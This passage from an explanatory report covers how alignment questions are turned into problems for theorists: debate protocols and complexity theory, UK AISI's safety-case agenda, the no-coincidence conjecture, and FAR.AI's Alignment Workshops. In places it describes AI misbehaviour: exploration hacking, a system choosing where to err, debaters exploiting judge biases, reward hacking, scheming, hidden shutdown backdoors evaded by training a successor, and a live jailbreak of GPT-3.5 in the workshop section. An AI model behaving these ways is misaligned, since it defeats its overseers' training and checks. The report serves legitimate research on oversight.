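O'Donovan and colleagues heard back from fewer than one in ten of the people they approached, and opinion may have shifted since 2024. Students, at least, have become much more interested. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

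### Complaints on both sides

Some academics stay away because of what they think of the people inviting them. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report the complaints they hear as organisers of that conference. Some academics consider alignment work sloppy and say its researchers reinvent known results, ignore the literature and the strongest criticism, and overrate themselves. Some alignment researchers consider academia slow, incremental and obsessed with credentials, and say academics avoid the hard problems, won't criticise misleading work in public and keep pursuing failed approaches.

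Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these complaints, and others support the first set. Researchers in natural language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Hobbhahn was surprised by how much useful academic work on interpretability and robustness already existed. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, and one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Publishing can be slow outside universities too, as ILIAD's first proceedings took more than eight months to appear.

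These complaints make a technical opening riskier than it looks. A visiting expert who hears a well-known result from their own field presented as new will conclude that the academics' complaints were right. Organisers therefore need someone from that field to check the problems beforehand. They also need to choose the veterans carefully, since a veteran who thinks professors are a waste of time won't start a project with one.

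### When to mention extinction

Hobbhahn's and Gates's findings support opening with a technical problem, at least for getting academics to listen. But neither measured how relevant people's later work was, which is the main worry of those who would state the long-term risk openly. One reader of the pilot study thought gentler introductions might lead people to topics that matter less for preventing a catastrophe. The researchers who told Hobbhahn that their existing work was really about safety had already moved partly in that direction. Another reader observed that academics often take "AI safety" to mean fairness or self-driving cars, and will keep doing so if nobody mentions extinction.

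Hiding the motive could also backfire. Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment researchers as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A guest who learns only at the event why the organisers care about a theorem may feel that the suspicion was justified. Hobbhahn avoided this risk by mentioning catastrophe on his poster and discussing extinction with anyone who asked.

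If a problem is exact, the solver's motives hardly matter, so organisers can put the mathematics in the invitation and explain why it matters for alignment in a sentence at the end. For a looser problem, such as "make this system's reasoning understandable", the invitation should describe the technical problem first and then explain the long-term risk. Some people will decline, but they probably would not have changed their research after attending.

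## Turning alignment questions into problems theorists can work on

Organisers can put mathematical problems in an invitation only if someone has already identified some in alignment. Few participants will change fields, so most will keep working on alignment after they return home only if the problems suit methods they already know.

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin works in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources that takes. He has spent most of his career on quantum computing. In *OpenAI!* (2022), he recalls that when readers of his blog asked what would get him to work on alignment, he answered that money wasn't the main thing and that he needed "an actual potentially-answerable technical question", even a small one. He added that he had a terrible record with subjects he merely felt he ought to work on.

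Few alignment questions start out as problems theorists can work on, so somebody has to translate them. Useful tests of a translation are whether it is precise, whether anybody can check an answer, whether the visiting academic's own field would publish one, and whether solving it would help to align an AI system. Precision and usefulness often conflict, because the easiest way to make a question exact is to leave out the part nobody understands.

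### From safety argument to subproblem

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, systematically turns alignment questions into problems for theorists. Its *Research Agenda* (2025) begins with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The team takes an existing proposal for aligning AI and sketches the safety case that a developer relying on it would have to make. It marks the steps that nobody can yet support and restates each one as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory or game theory. Then it looks for experts in that field who don't work on alignment and offers them funding.

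Jacob Pfau, a member of the team, argues in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that testing can't cover every situation in advance, and that proving a model obeys its specification on every input looks out of reach. The team instead wants to prove that a training method would produce a safe system if training ran to its end point, and then use experiments to show that training got there. Once the argument is split into pieces, many researchers can attempt the same piece at once.

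The team's worked example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A developer who trains a system this way has to defend four claims: training taught the system to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers when both sides play well, the system will behave much the same in use as in training, and being right most of the time is safe enough.

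Showing that training worked is a problem for learning theory. A system might avoid trying certain behaviours so that training can't change them, which alignment researchers call exploration hacking. Theorists can prove that training reaches the best solution when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the team hopes singular learning theory will help. It studies models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

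Being right most of the time may not be enough, because a capable system might choose where to make its errors. Standard theory guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, but treats the errors as random. Averaging over many outputs would help, except where a single dishonest answer could do serious harm.

The team has also turned the worry that a well-behaved system is hiding something into a search problem. Given a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs, the task is to find a nearby input on which it behaves badly. People who study how neural networks work internally can work on that without having to explain the whole network.

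UK AISI thinks the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment. It also admits that many problems on its list are "not concrete enough to work on yet". A doctoral student could immediately start working on whether a particular proof still works with less accurate probability estimates, but another problem on the list is to define honesty formally. A reader of the agenda pointed out that some concepts, such as systematic human error, can expand to include the entire alignment problem, which makes them too hard to define before applying them. That seems right, and suggests the procedure works best on the parts of a safety case furthest from human values.

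### Debate as a problem in complexity theory

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which attempts to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. UK AISI, which funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, describes the idea on the project's website as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed doing this with a zero-sum game. Two AI systems see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

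Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing before a judge about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The full case for any destination contains thousands of considerations, but the judge has to follow only the one line of argument that the debaters choose as each looks for the other's weakest point.

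To find out how much such a game could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can settle the questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer.

If one prover gives the judge H a single piece of evidence x, the judge can settle any question q of the form "is there an x such that H accepts q and x?" These questions make up the class NP. A completed sudoku is this kind of evidence, since it is hard to find but easy to check. But some truths have no short evidence. For example, a proof that a move in Go wins is long because it has to deal with every possible reply.

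A second prover, Bob, supplies the replies. Now Alice is right if there is an x such that, for every y Bob can offer, H accepts. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the question. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem states that every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form. The debater defending the true answer has a winning strategy, so under perfect play the true answer wins.

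Counting primes shows how it works. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the numbers below 8, which contain four primes, and the numbers from 8 to 15, which contain two. To reach seven she must exaggerate in at least one half, perhaps by claiming three in the upper half. Bob points to that half, and she has to split her claim again. After four rounds she is claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime, and the judge can check this by dividing it by three. A hundred rounds would settle the count for all numbers up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Without Bob, the judge wouldn't know which half to follow, and picking halves at random would lead to Alice's lie one time in 16 here and one time in 2^100 in the larger case.

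The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can prove any statement in PSPACE, not just those in NP, to a judge who can ask it random questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this didn't make the second debater unnecessary. The theorem needs a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Theorists therefore model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing its workings. The debate theorem "relativises", meaning it still holds when the computation can consult any such oracle, but IP = PSPACE doesn't.

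Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies. They said that debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that only experiments can test this claim.

### Making the debaters and the judge realistic

Real AI systems have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgements is fixed, however large the task. If an AI system drafts a legal contract, for example, a person reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The researchers also covered judges whose answers vary at random, and wrote the main theorem for that case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

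Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little the judge needs to read. Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the computation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three of Alice's values. A million gates therefore require about 23 bits. The paper's summary, that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem, is a little optimistic, because the bound grows with the size of the circuit needed to check the debate. A trillion gates would require about 43 bits. That is still very few, but the result again assumes debaters with unlimited power.

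The same paper gives complexity theorists a reason to care about debate even if they have no interest in AI. Finding an explicit problem in NP for which the judge must read at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, where n is the input length, would prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such lower bound proved so far is about 5n.

Experiments with debate had exposed a flaw, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the error in a reasonable time. Bob can't point to it, so he loses. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have Bob estimate the probability that each step is right instead of finding the faulty one, and Alice has to challenge an estimate she thinks is off. If Bob can't tell the steps apart, he can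 say 99% for each. Together, these estimates imply about one error in the hundred steps, which is reason enough to doubt the conclusion. Alice can't show that any one estimate is badly wrong unless she knows where the error is.

This version assumes that arguments are stable, meaning small errors along the way don't change the final answer. UK AISI concedes that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, a debate might begin by spelling out what the question means, and a mistake there invalidates everything that follows.

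Chen and colleagues doubt other assumptions of debate, which needs two equally capable systems with a real incentive to oppose each other, and needs one of them to be truthful. They therefore went back to a single prover. Other cryptographers had shown that no one-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers changes. In one of their protocols, the judge spot-checks 2/ε answers. If more than a fraction ε are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is under 14%. When ε is 1%, the judge makes 200 checks, however many human judgements the task involves.

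Their opening example is a long contract, which isn't robust because one bad clause spoils it. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each point and taking the majority view. But with 1,000 clauses, about one wrong answer in 2,000 is enough to produce a false majority on a single clause. So ε would have to be smaller than that, and the judge would need more than 4,000 checks. A second debater avoids the need for so many checks by pointing to the bad clause.

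Debate therefore does well on most of the four questions. The statements are exact, and a program can check the proofs. Publication is a little less certain. The doubly-efficient protocol appeared at ICML, but the impossibility result that Chen and colleagues start from appeared at a cryptography conference, under a title that doesn't mention AI. Whether any of this would help align an AI system depends largely on the judge.

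### When the judge is biased

The theorems can still hold when judges make random mistakes. A judge who errs in a predictable direction is a bigger problem, because a debater trained to win will learn to exploit the bias. Stronger debaters should exploit it better, and lying may then be easier than refuting a lie.

*London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the organisers, the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI told the meeting in March that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. The account gives his finding one sentence and no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. At the same workshop, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind reported that debate with another language model as judge can reduce reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers want. Both findings could be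 true, since a second debater may expose some of a judge's mistakes and exploit others.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a similar weakness in human judges, whose verdicts can shift towards whichever side uses a technique that triggers a bias. It suggests making judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as some have proposed for courtrooms, but leaves evaluating this to others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

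Irving has acknowledged in an online comment that systematic bias can break debate before training begins. In one of his examples, many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to check safety research done by AI, and the people judging that research will want to believe that a new safety scheme works.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to turn this into a subproblem too. It assumes that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The task is to design a protocol that detects when errors on that fraction could reverse the answer, and reports uncertainty in those cases. Theorists can work on this without knowing any psychology, but cognitive scientists, whom UK AISI has also invited to take part, still have to find out whether real human errors are that rare.

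### The no-coincidence conjecture

Debate treats an AI system as a black box that produces arguments. Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, has also asked what people could learn by looking inside the system. One question is whether, when a system has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is always a reason that someone could write down.

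Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, give the exact statement. Take a random reversible circuit C, which turns 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output, so a typical circuit has about 2^n counterexamples. When n is 10, that is about a thousand, and the chance of having none is roughly e^(−1024). The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

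- for every circuit with the property P, some explanation makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

The 99% requirement is lenient, because far fewer than one in a hundred circuits have the property. V can therefore accept explanations that fall well short of a proof, as long as they rarely exist for ordinary circuits. If the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves evidence that an investigator could find, which is encouraging for people trying to explain neural networks. If it is false, circuits whose behaviour can't be explained may be common, and some could exist inside AI models.

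The conjecture is precise but might be hard to settle. Someone could prove it by producing V. Disproving it outright would be much harder. If P were equal to NP, a computer could quickly decide whether a circuit had the property, so V could ignore the explanation and the conjecture would be true. An unconditional disproof would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, which is the most famous open problem in the field. A realistic refutation would have to rest on an unproven assumption, as most of cryptography does.

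AI models are neural networks, and it is unclear how much they resemble random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which random networks the question makes sense for. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the rule that each artificial neuron applies to its input. With some rules, a deep random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, so it can't stand in for a random function. They found that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero over the standard normal distribution:

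E[σ(z)] = 0, where z is a standard normal variable

The proof follows the correlation k between the network's internal values for two different inputs. One layer turns k into

f(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

where a₀ is the average of σ and the other coefficients describe the rest of its shape. If a₀ is zero, then f(0) is zero, and layer after layer drives the correlation down to nothing. Otherwise it settles somewhere above zero. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Two inputs with no correlation at all would have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and further layers push it towards 1. ReLU therefore fails, as does the similar function GeLU, while tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, passes. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes it pass as well.

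The result applies only to networks with random weights whose width grows exponentially with their depth, and it relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. AI systems get their abilities from training, which might also hide something in them, so even a full answer for random networks would be only indirectly relevant to alignment.

Dunbar and Aaronson haven't settled the conjecture, and Aaronson doubts it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, he said he suspects that when a random network has the rare property, it usually has it for some inscrutable reason. He still likes the question because either answer would reveal something about the prospects for understanding neural networks.

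### Watermarks and backdoors

Aaronson's best-known work on AI safety is a way of watermarking text. A language model chooses each word partly at random. His scheme replaces some of that randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key, so the quality of the text doesn't change and anyone with the key can later recognise it. The problem is precisely defined and answers are easy to test, and theorists have followed it up enthusiastically. But a student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it, and some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues told him that they care about preventing a catastrophe rather than catching students who cheat.

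Undetectable backdoors are closer to alignment, because developers might use one to hide a shutdown instruction in a model so well that even the model couldn't find it. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is provably possible for some kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, although other theorists have since found technical problems in the paper. Aaronson points out that even with a perfect proof, a hostile system could train a successor that doesn't have the instruction. He would like a definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities that are useful to it, but nobody has one yet.

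### What resists formalisation

After several years in the field, including two at OpenAI, Aaronson told the same workshop that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, and offered separate examples instead. He also raised a serious objection to his own work, which is that theorems such as IP = PSPACE help a weak judge check a strong prover only if somebody has already stated the claim mathematically. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" mathematically, and he suggested that doing so might be 90% of the problem.

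Debate partly avoids the problem of defining "what I want" by asking a person whenever it matters, which is why the theory needs an oracle. But the answers then depend on someone who may be biased, tired or out of their depth. The theorems also assume that the judge has a description of the computation but lacks the computing power to run it. Chen and colleagues list among their open questions what to do when nobody can describe the task, which is the situation that worries alignment researchers most. UK AISI narrows its target to honesty, partly because honesty is easier to be precise about, but still has no formal definition of it.

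Despite this objection, a safety case still needs the smaller theorems. But a visiting theorist can solve a subproblem completely and leave the system no safer if the surrounding argument fails elsewhere, and organisers should tell guests this. At the London workshop, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how companies train AI systems. He advised theorists to work on things practitioners care about, make predictions that experiments can test, and account for computing costs.

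### When AI systems prove the theorems

By 2026, AI systems were producing original research mathematics, which weakens one reason for recruiting theorists. Exact problems with checkable answers suit these systems, because they can try many proofs and keep one that passes. Organisers are therefore least likely to need a professor for subproblems that pass the first two of the four questions. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that there was room for ten times as many theorists, which is probably too high if it counts only the people needed to prove things.

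Deciding what to prove is harder to hand over. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the "human judgement" in a definition matches how people judge. Several of the most useful contributions to debate research were insights about what to prove: that an argument could contain a wrong step no one could find, that results had to still hold when an oracle was added, and that judges' mistakes might not be random.

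Aleksandr Bowkis of UK AISI warned at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that even well-intentioned AI agents doing alignment research can produce work that looks plausible but is wrong, in ways that neither people nor other agents easily notice. Formal proofs are less prone to such errors than the informal arguments that connect them to real systems, so experienced theorists would be most useful as critics of those arguments.

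AI may become good at choosing definitions too. For now, faster proofs could help with recruitment, because a professor can explore a side problem without giving up a year to it. Organisers who expect AI to keep improving at mathematics should spend more of a workshop arguing about how to state problems, and less handing out problems that are already fully stated.

### How the authors found each other

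None of these papers credits a meeting. Irving, Christiano and Amodei were colleagues at OpenAI when they proposed debate, and Dunbar was an undergraduate at Aaronson's university. But acknowledgements are a poor record of introductions, since few people credit a workshop for an informal conversation they had there.

Aaronson says he had known about the people who worried about AI risk since about 2005, but kept his distance because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do. By 2022, new AI systems had changed his mind about the urgency, and Christiano, whom he had taught as an undergraduate at MIT, had helped show that complexity theory might apply. Then Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange on the blog and wrote to ask if he was serious. Aaronson had already accepted the job when he spent a week meeting safety researchers in the San Francisco area.

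*Debate is efficient with your time* is the clearest case of established academics coauthoring a paper with alignment researchers. Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers wrote it with two people from UK AISI and two from Google DeepMind. How the six came to collaborate isn't on record.

*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper by MIT cryptographers, quotes a 2025 post in which Irving and Simon Marshall, both of UK AISI, argued that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. The paper aims to meet that requirement with one prover, and it acknowledges support from the Alignment Project. The subproblem procedure seems to have worked here as UK AISI intended, since the cryptographers took up an exact, published requirement and received funding, though it isn't clear whether the requirement or the funding reached them first.

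## Two-day workshops by invitation: the Alignment Workshop series

The theorists who work on debate mostly came to alignment through colleagues, former students and blog posts. The organisers of the Alignment Workshops try to create such introductions by inviting leading machine learning researchers to spend a day or two with people who already work on alignment.

The first workshop took place in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023) reports that 80 machine learning researchers attended and that the organisers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University.

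Insiders gave nearly all of the seven main talks. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave the first, on the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Paul Christiano spoke on how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover, and Ajeya Cotra on why safety is hard to measure once a model understands its own situation. The other four talks covered technical work, such as training models with human feedback and studying the inner workings of neural networks.

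Hobbhahn's experience suggests that talk of AI takeover puts academics off. But these guests had already agreed to spend two days on alignment, and most of the people making the argument were fellow AI researchers.

Guests gave 19 lightning talks, and 13 of the speakers held university posts. Some used their talks to disagree. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, urged the audience to focus on the medium term. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Google argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. If true, this would weaken the fear that a powerful system will single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. According to Ngo, the recordings include many interruptions and debates.

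Guests who are asked to speak also have to work out how their own research relates to alignment. Aleksander Madry of MIT, for example, presented "datamodels", which predict how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, as a new approach to alignment. This could be a sensible first step into the field or the kind of relabelling that organisers worry about, and it isn't possible to tell which from the talk's title.

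### Eight workshops

FAR.AI has run every workshop since the first. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it says it aims to teach machine learning researchers about the latest safety research and make it easier for them to find collaborators and stay involved. The dates below come from its list of *Past Events*, and the attendance figures come from the organisers' accounts of each meeting.

| Workshop | Date | Length | Attendance | Adjoining conference |
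|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 2 days | 80 | None |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 2 days | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 1 day, plus an unconference | 129 | ICML |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | 2 days | 160 | None |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | 1 day | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | 2 days | Over 300 | NeurIPS |
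| London | 2–3 March 2026 | 2 days | Over 200 | None |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | 1 day | Nearly 200 | ICML |

Five of the eight workshops were held alongside a major machine learning conference, and three lasted only a day. The attendance figures add up to nearly 1,400, but this counts repeat attendees each time they came.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant if the grant covered the whole cost. If the workshop was as good at starting collaborations as the political scientists' annual meeting, three or four of the 149 participants would later write a paper with someone they wouldn't otherwise have worked with, at a cost of roughly $40,000 to $55,000 per such participant. That is less than the yearly cost of an average project in FLI's 2015 program, and a good price if the papers are about alignment and at least one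 author is new to it.

Funding has since grown. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $6.65 million over two years, though this also pays for staff, outreach and FAR.AI's other events.

### How the days work

Researchers who want to attend fill in an expression of interest. According to *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London meeting, the form asked about applicants' experience and interest in alignment, what they hoped to get out of the workshop and whom they wanted to meet. The newcomer was a fellow at ERA:AI, a Cambridge training program that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, but only about 15% of the fellows who applied for the workshop were invited.

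Talks fill much of the schedule. The one-day Singapore workshop had more than 40 presentations, including 20 five-minute lightning talks, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Some of the time went to office hours. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), the Santa Cruz workshop ran several tracks and held open discussions in the evenings, including a post-mortem on SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety. The San Diego workshop also had a panel of leading funders of alignment research.

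The talks are a useful survey of the field. The London newcomer, who had moved from physics and industry, picked up the vocabulary quickly by hearing many talks in a row. But a listener doesn't get to know a speaker in five minutes, and research on scientific meetings suggests that collaborations come from conversations in small groups.

Participants arrange most of those conversations themselves. In London, an app called SwapCard listed everyone attending and let them book one-to-one meetings. The newcomer had three or four of these a day, meeting six to eight of the more than 200 attendees this way, and met more people over coffee and meals. There were also discussion groups, including one on interpretability.

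Scialog's organisers, by contrast, assign everyone to groups of three or four. Letting attendees choose whom to talk to works well if they know whom they need to meet. A complexity theorist who has never read an alignment paper doesn't know this, and may spend the breaks with colleagues from their own field. The question about whom applicants want to meet could help organisers make introductions, but the guests who most need introductions will find it hardest to answer.

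The London workshop was off the record by default, according to its event page, *London Alignment Workshop*. Speakers could choose to put their remarks on the record. Journalists could attend but had to wear press badges, and could report a conversation only if the other person explicitly agreed. These rules were looser than those of FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which barred the press altogether, but they still let professors express doubts about their own field, or about alignment, without being quoted in the news. FAR.AI also posts recordings of many talks, which reach people who weren't invited.

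Evening socials and an unconference were open to a wider group than the workshops. FAR.AI reports in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) that more than 500 people came to the evening social in New Orleans, over three times the number at the workshop. In Vienna, about 250 researchers came to the open social, and nearly 100 people attended an unconference the next day, with 18 lightning talks and five sessions on topics of their choice (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). A social requires much less commitment from a curious researcher than a workshop does, but organisers learn less about who came and have no easy way to follow up with them.

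In some of the best uses of the format, academics have brought lessons and criticism to alignment researchers, which can improve the field's research even if the academics never join it. In Vienna, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a decade of research into adversarial attacks, in which people alter an input so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers had published thousands of papers on defences but made little progress, and he asked alignment researchers to choose their problems carefully and develop good evaluations first. At the London workshop, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and UK AISI compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape language research of the 1970s, and argued that the scheming research's methods may be circular.

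### What the February 2023 speakers did next

The first workshop took place more than three years ago, long enough to look for lasting effects. The published programmes allow a rough check, because they show who came back and what they talked about.

Six of the 13 academics who gave lightning talks in San Francisco also spoke in New Orleans ten months later, according to the session list in *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*.

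| Speaker | San Francisco, February 2023 | New Orleans, December 2023 | Later workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boaz Barak | Focusing on the medium term | Impossibility of strong watermarking | None found |
| Sam Bowman | Measuring progress on scalable oversight | Debate as a form of oversight | San Diego 2025 |
| Vincent Conitzer | His Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Foundations of cooperative AI | Vienna 2024, London 2026 |
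| Roger Grosse | Influence functions | Influence functions | None found |
| Zico Kolter | Checking language models' output by hand | Attacks on aligned language models | Singapore 2025 |
| Aleksander Madry | Datamodels | Preparedness at OpenAI | None found |

Bowman, Conitzer and Grosse presented the same subjects when they returned. Grosse's method, for example, traces a model's answer to the training data that influenced it most, and he was already applying it to language models in February. So these three became interested in alignment before the workshop.

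The other three had new topics. Barak's watermarking result concerns the kind of scheme Scott Aaronson had designed for OpenAI. Aaronson also spoke in San Francisco, though his talk was about backdoors. Tan singles out Kolter's talk, in which Kolter bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards live and got it to help with hotwiring a car. Kolter and Madry were both known before 2023 for studying adversarial attacks, so this was a new application of an old interest. In Singapore, Kolter presented a way to stop people from copying a model by training another one on its output, and he later contributed to that city's joint statement on safety research.

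Madry's move is the largest change. In February he was an MIT professor presenting his group's technique, and by December he was speaking about OpenAI's Preparedness work, which deals with serious risks from its models before they arise. People from OpenAI helped organise the February workshop, so it may have helped the company recruit him, but he may equally have been talking to the company already.

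Conitzer, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon, has stayed longest. In Vienna, he argued for using social choice theory to structure how people and AI systems interact. In London, he proposed making safety tests indistinguishable from real use by applying "imperfect recall", the branch of game theory about players who can't remember what has already happened. Cotra had raised nearly the same problem in San Francisco three years earlier. His proposal fits what organisers hope for, since it applies tools from his own field to an alignment question. But the title of his first talk already mentions a lab for cooperative AI, so he might well have reached the problem without hearing her.

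The other seven academics don't appear in the published programmes of the later workshops. They include Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who had compared the concepts inside neural networks with people's, and Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who had spoken about how learning systems behave in groups. They may still be interested in alignment. Aaronson, who is also one of the seven, has continued to write and speak about it, though the workshop can't be credited with his interest because he had taken his job at OpenAI the year before.

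A list of talks is also a limited test because it leaves out what someone published elsewhere, which students they took on and whom they met between sessions. Speakers were probably more involved than the average guest, because organisers ask people to speak when they already have something to say about the subject. If the 80 participants included the 25 speakers, about 55 people attended without speaking. They were the most likely newcomers, and Ngo doesn't name them.

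The timing also makes the workshop's effect hard to judge. ChatGPT had made many researchers think again about AI, including some who hadn't spoken at the workshop. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, was once sceptical about the risks but changed his mind after ChatGPT's release, according to the Singapore account. He gave the keynote in New Orleans. Some of the San Francisco guests would no doubt have taken up safety that year without the workshop, and others may have come because they were already reconsidering.

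In their accounts of the later workshops, the organisers don't name any paper, grant or appointment that resulted from one. Tan writes that the collaborations fostered in New Orleans will "play a crucial role" in the future of AI, but gives no examples. The dated accounts came out within about two months of each meeting, too early to report most papers, and FAR.AI has published no later follow-up of the participants.

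### Testimonials and a newcomer's account

FAR.AI's event pages carry testimonials from three well-known researchers. Anca Dragan, director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and a professor at Berkeley, calls the workshop her "go-to event in alignment". Brad Knox of UT Austin writes that it was the "most productive academic event per unit of time" he had attended. Bengio praises FAR.AI's conferences for supporting coordinated global action on safety research.

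The organiser chose to publish these endorsements, and all three people have had a part in the series. Dragan opened the Santa Cruz workshop and sat on its programme committee. Knox spoke in New Orleans and helped choose the programme in Vienna, and Bengio has given three keynotes. Their praise is still some evidence that the workshops are useful, since busy people don't keep returning to meetings that waste their time. But none of them mentions a project or a collaborator, and none was on the San Francisco speaker list.

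*My First AI Safety Workshop* describes one newcomer's experience in more detail. The newcomer was working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It is hard to tell whether a method has removed the knowledge or just stopped the model from expressing it. The newcomer asked many people why researchers usually study a model's activations, which change with every input, instead of its weights, which don't. Some preferred activations and others saw problems with both. The most useful reply was to ask what exactly the project was trying to find out.

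Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who had thought about the problem for longer and criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Over coffee, another researcher shared a paper she was working on and suggested getting in touch after the fellowship about possibly collaborating.

The recommendations show one way a large meeting can help. Other participants knew who the right person was when neither the app nor the newcomer had found him. This only works when enough participants know the field, which is a good argument for inviting plenty of veterans.

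The account dates from the month of the workshop, so it can't show whether the possible collaboration happened. It also describes only one person's experience, as its author stresses. The author was already partway through a safety fellowship and working on a safety project, so the workshop helped someone who had already decided to enter the field.

### Has the audience changed?

Three years earlier, the London newcomer's place might have gone to an established academic with no background in safety. FAR.AI doesn't publish how many participants are attending for the first time or how many already work on alignment, so the speakers are the best available guide to who attends.

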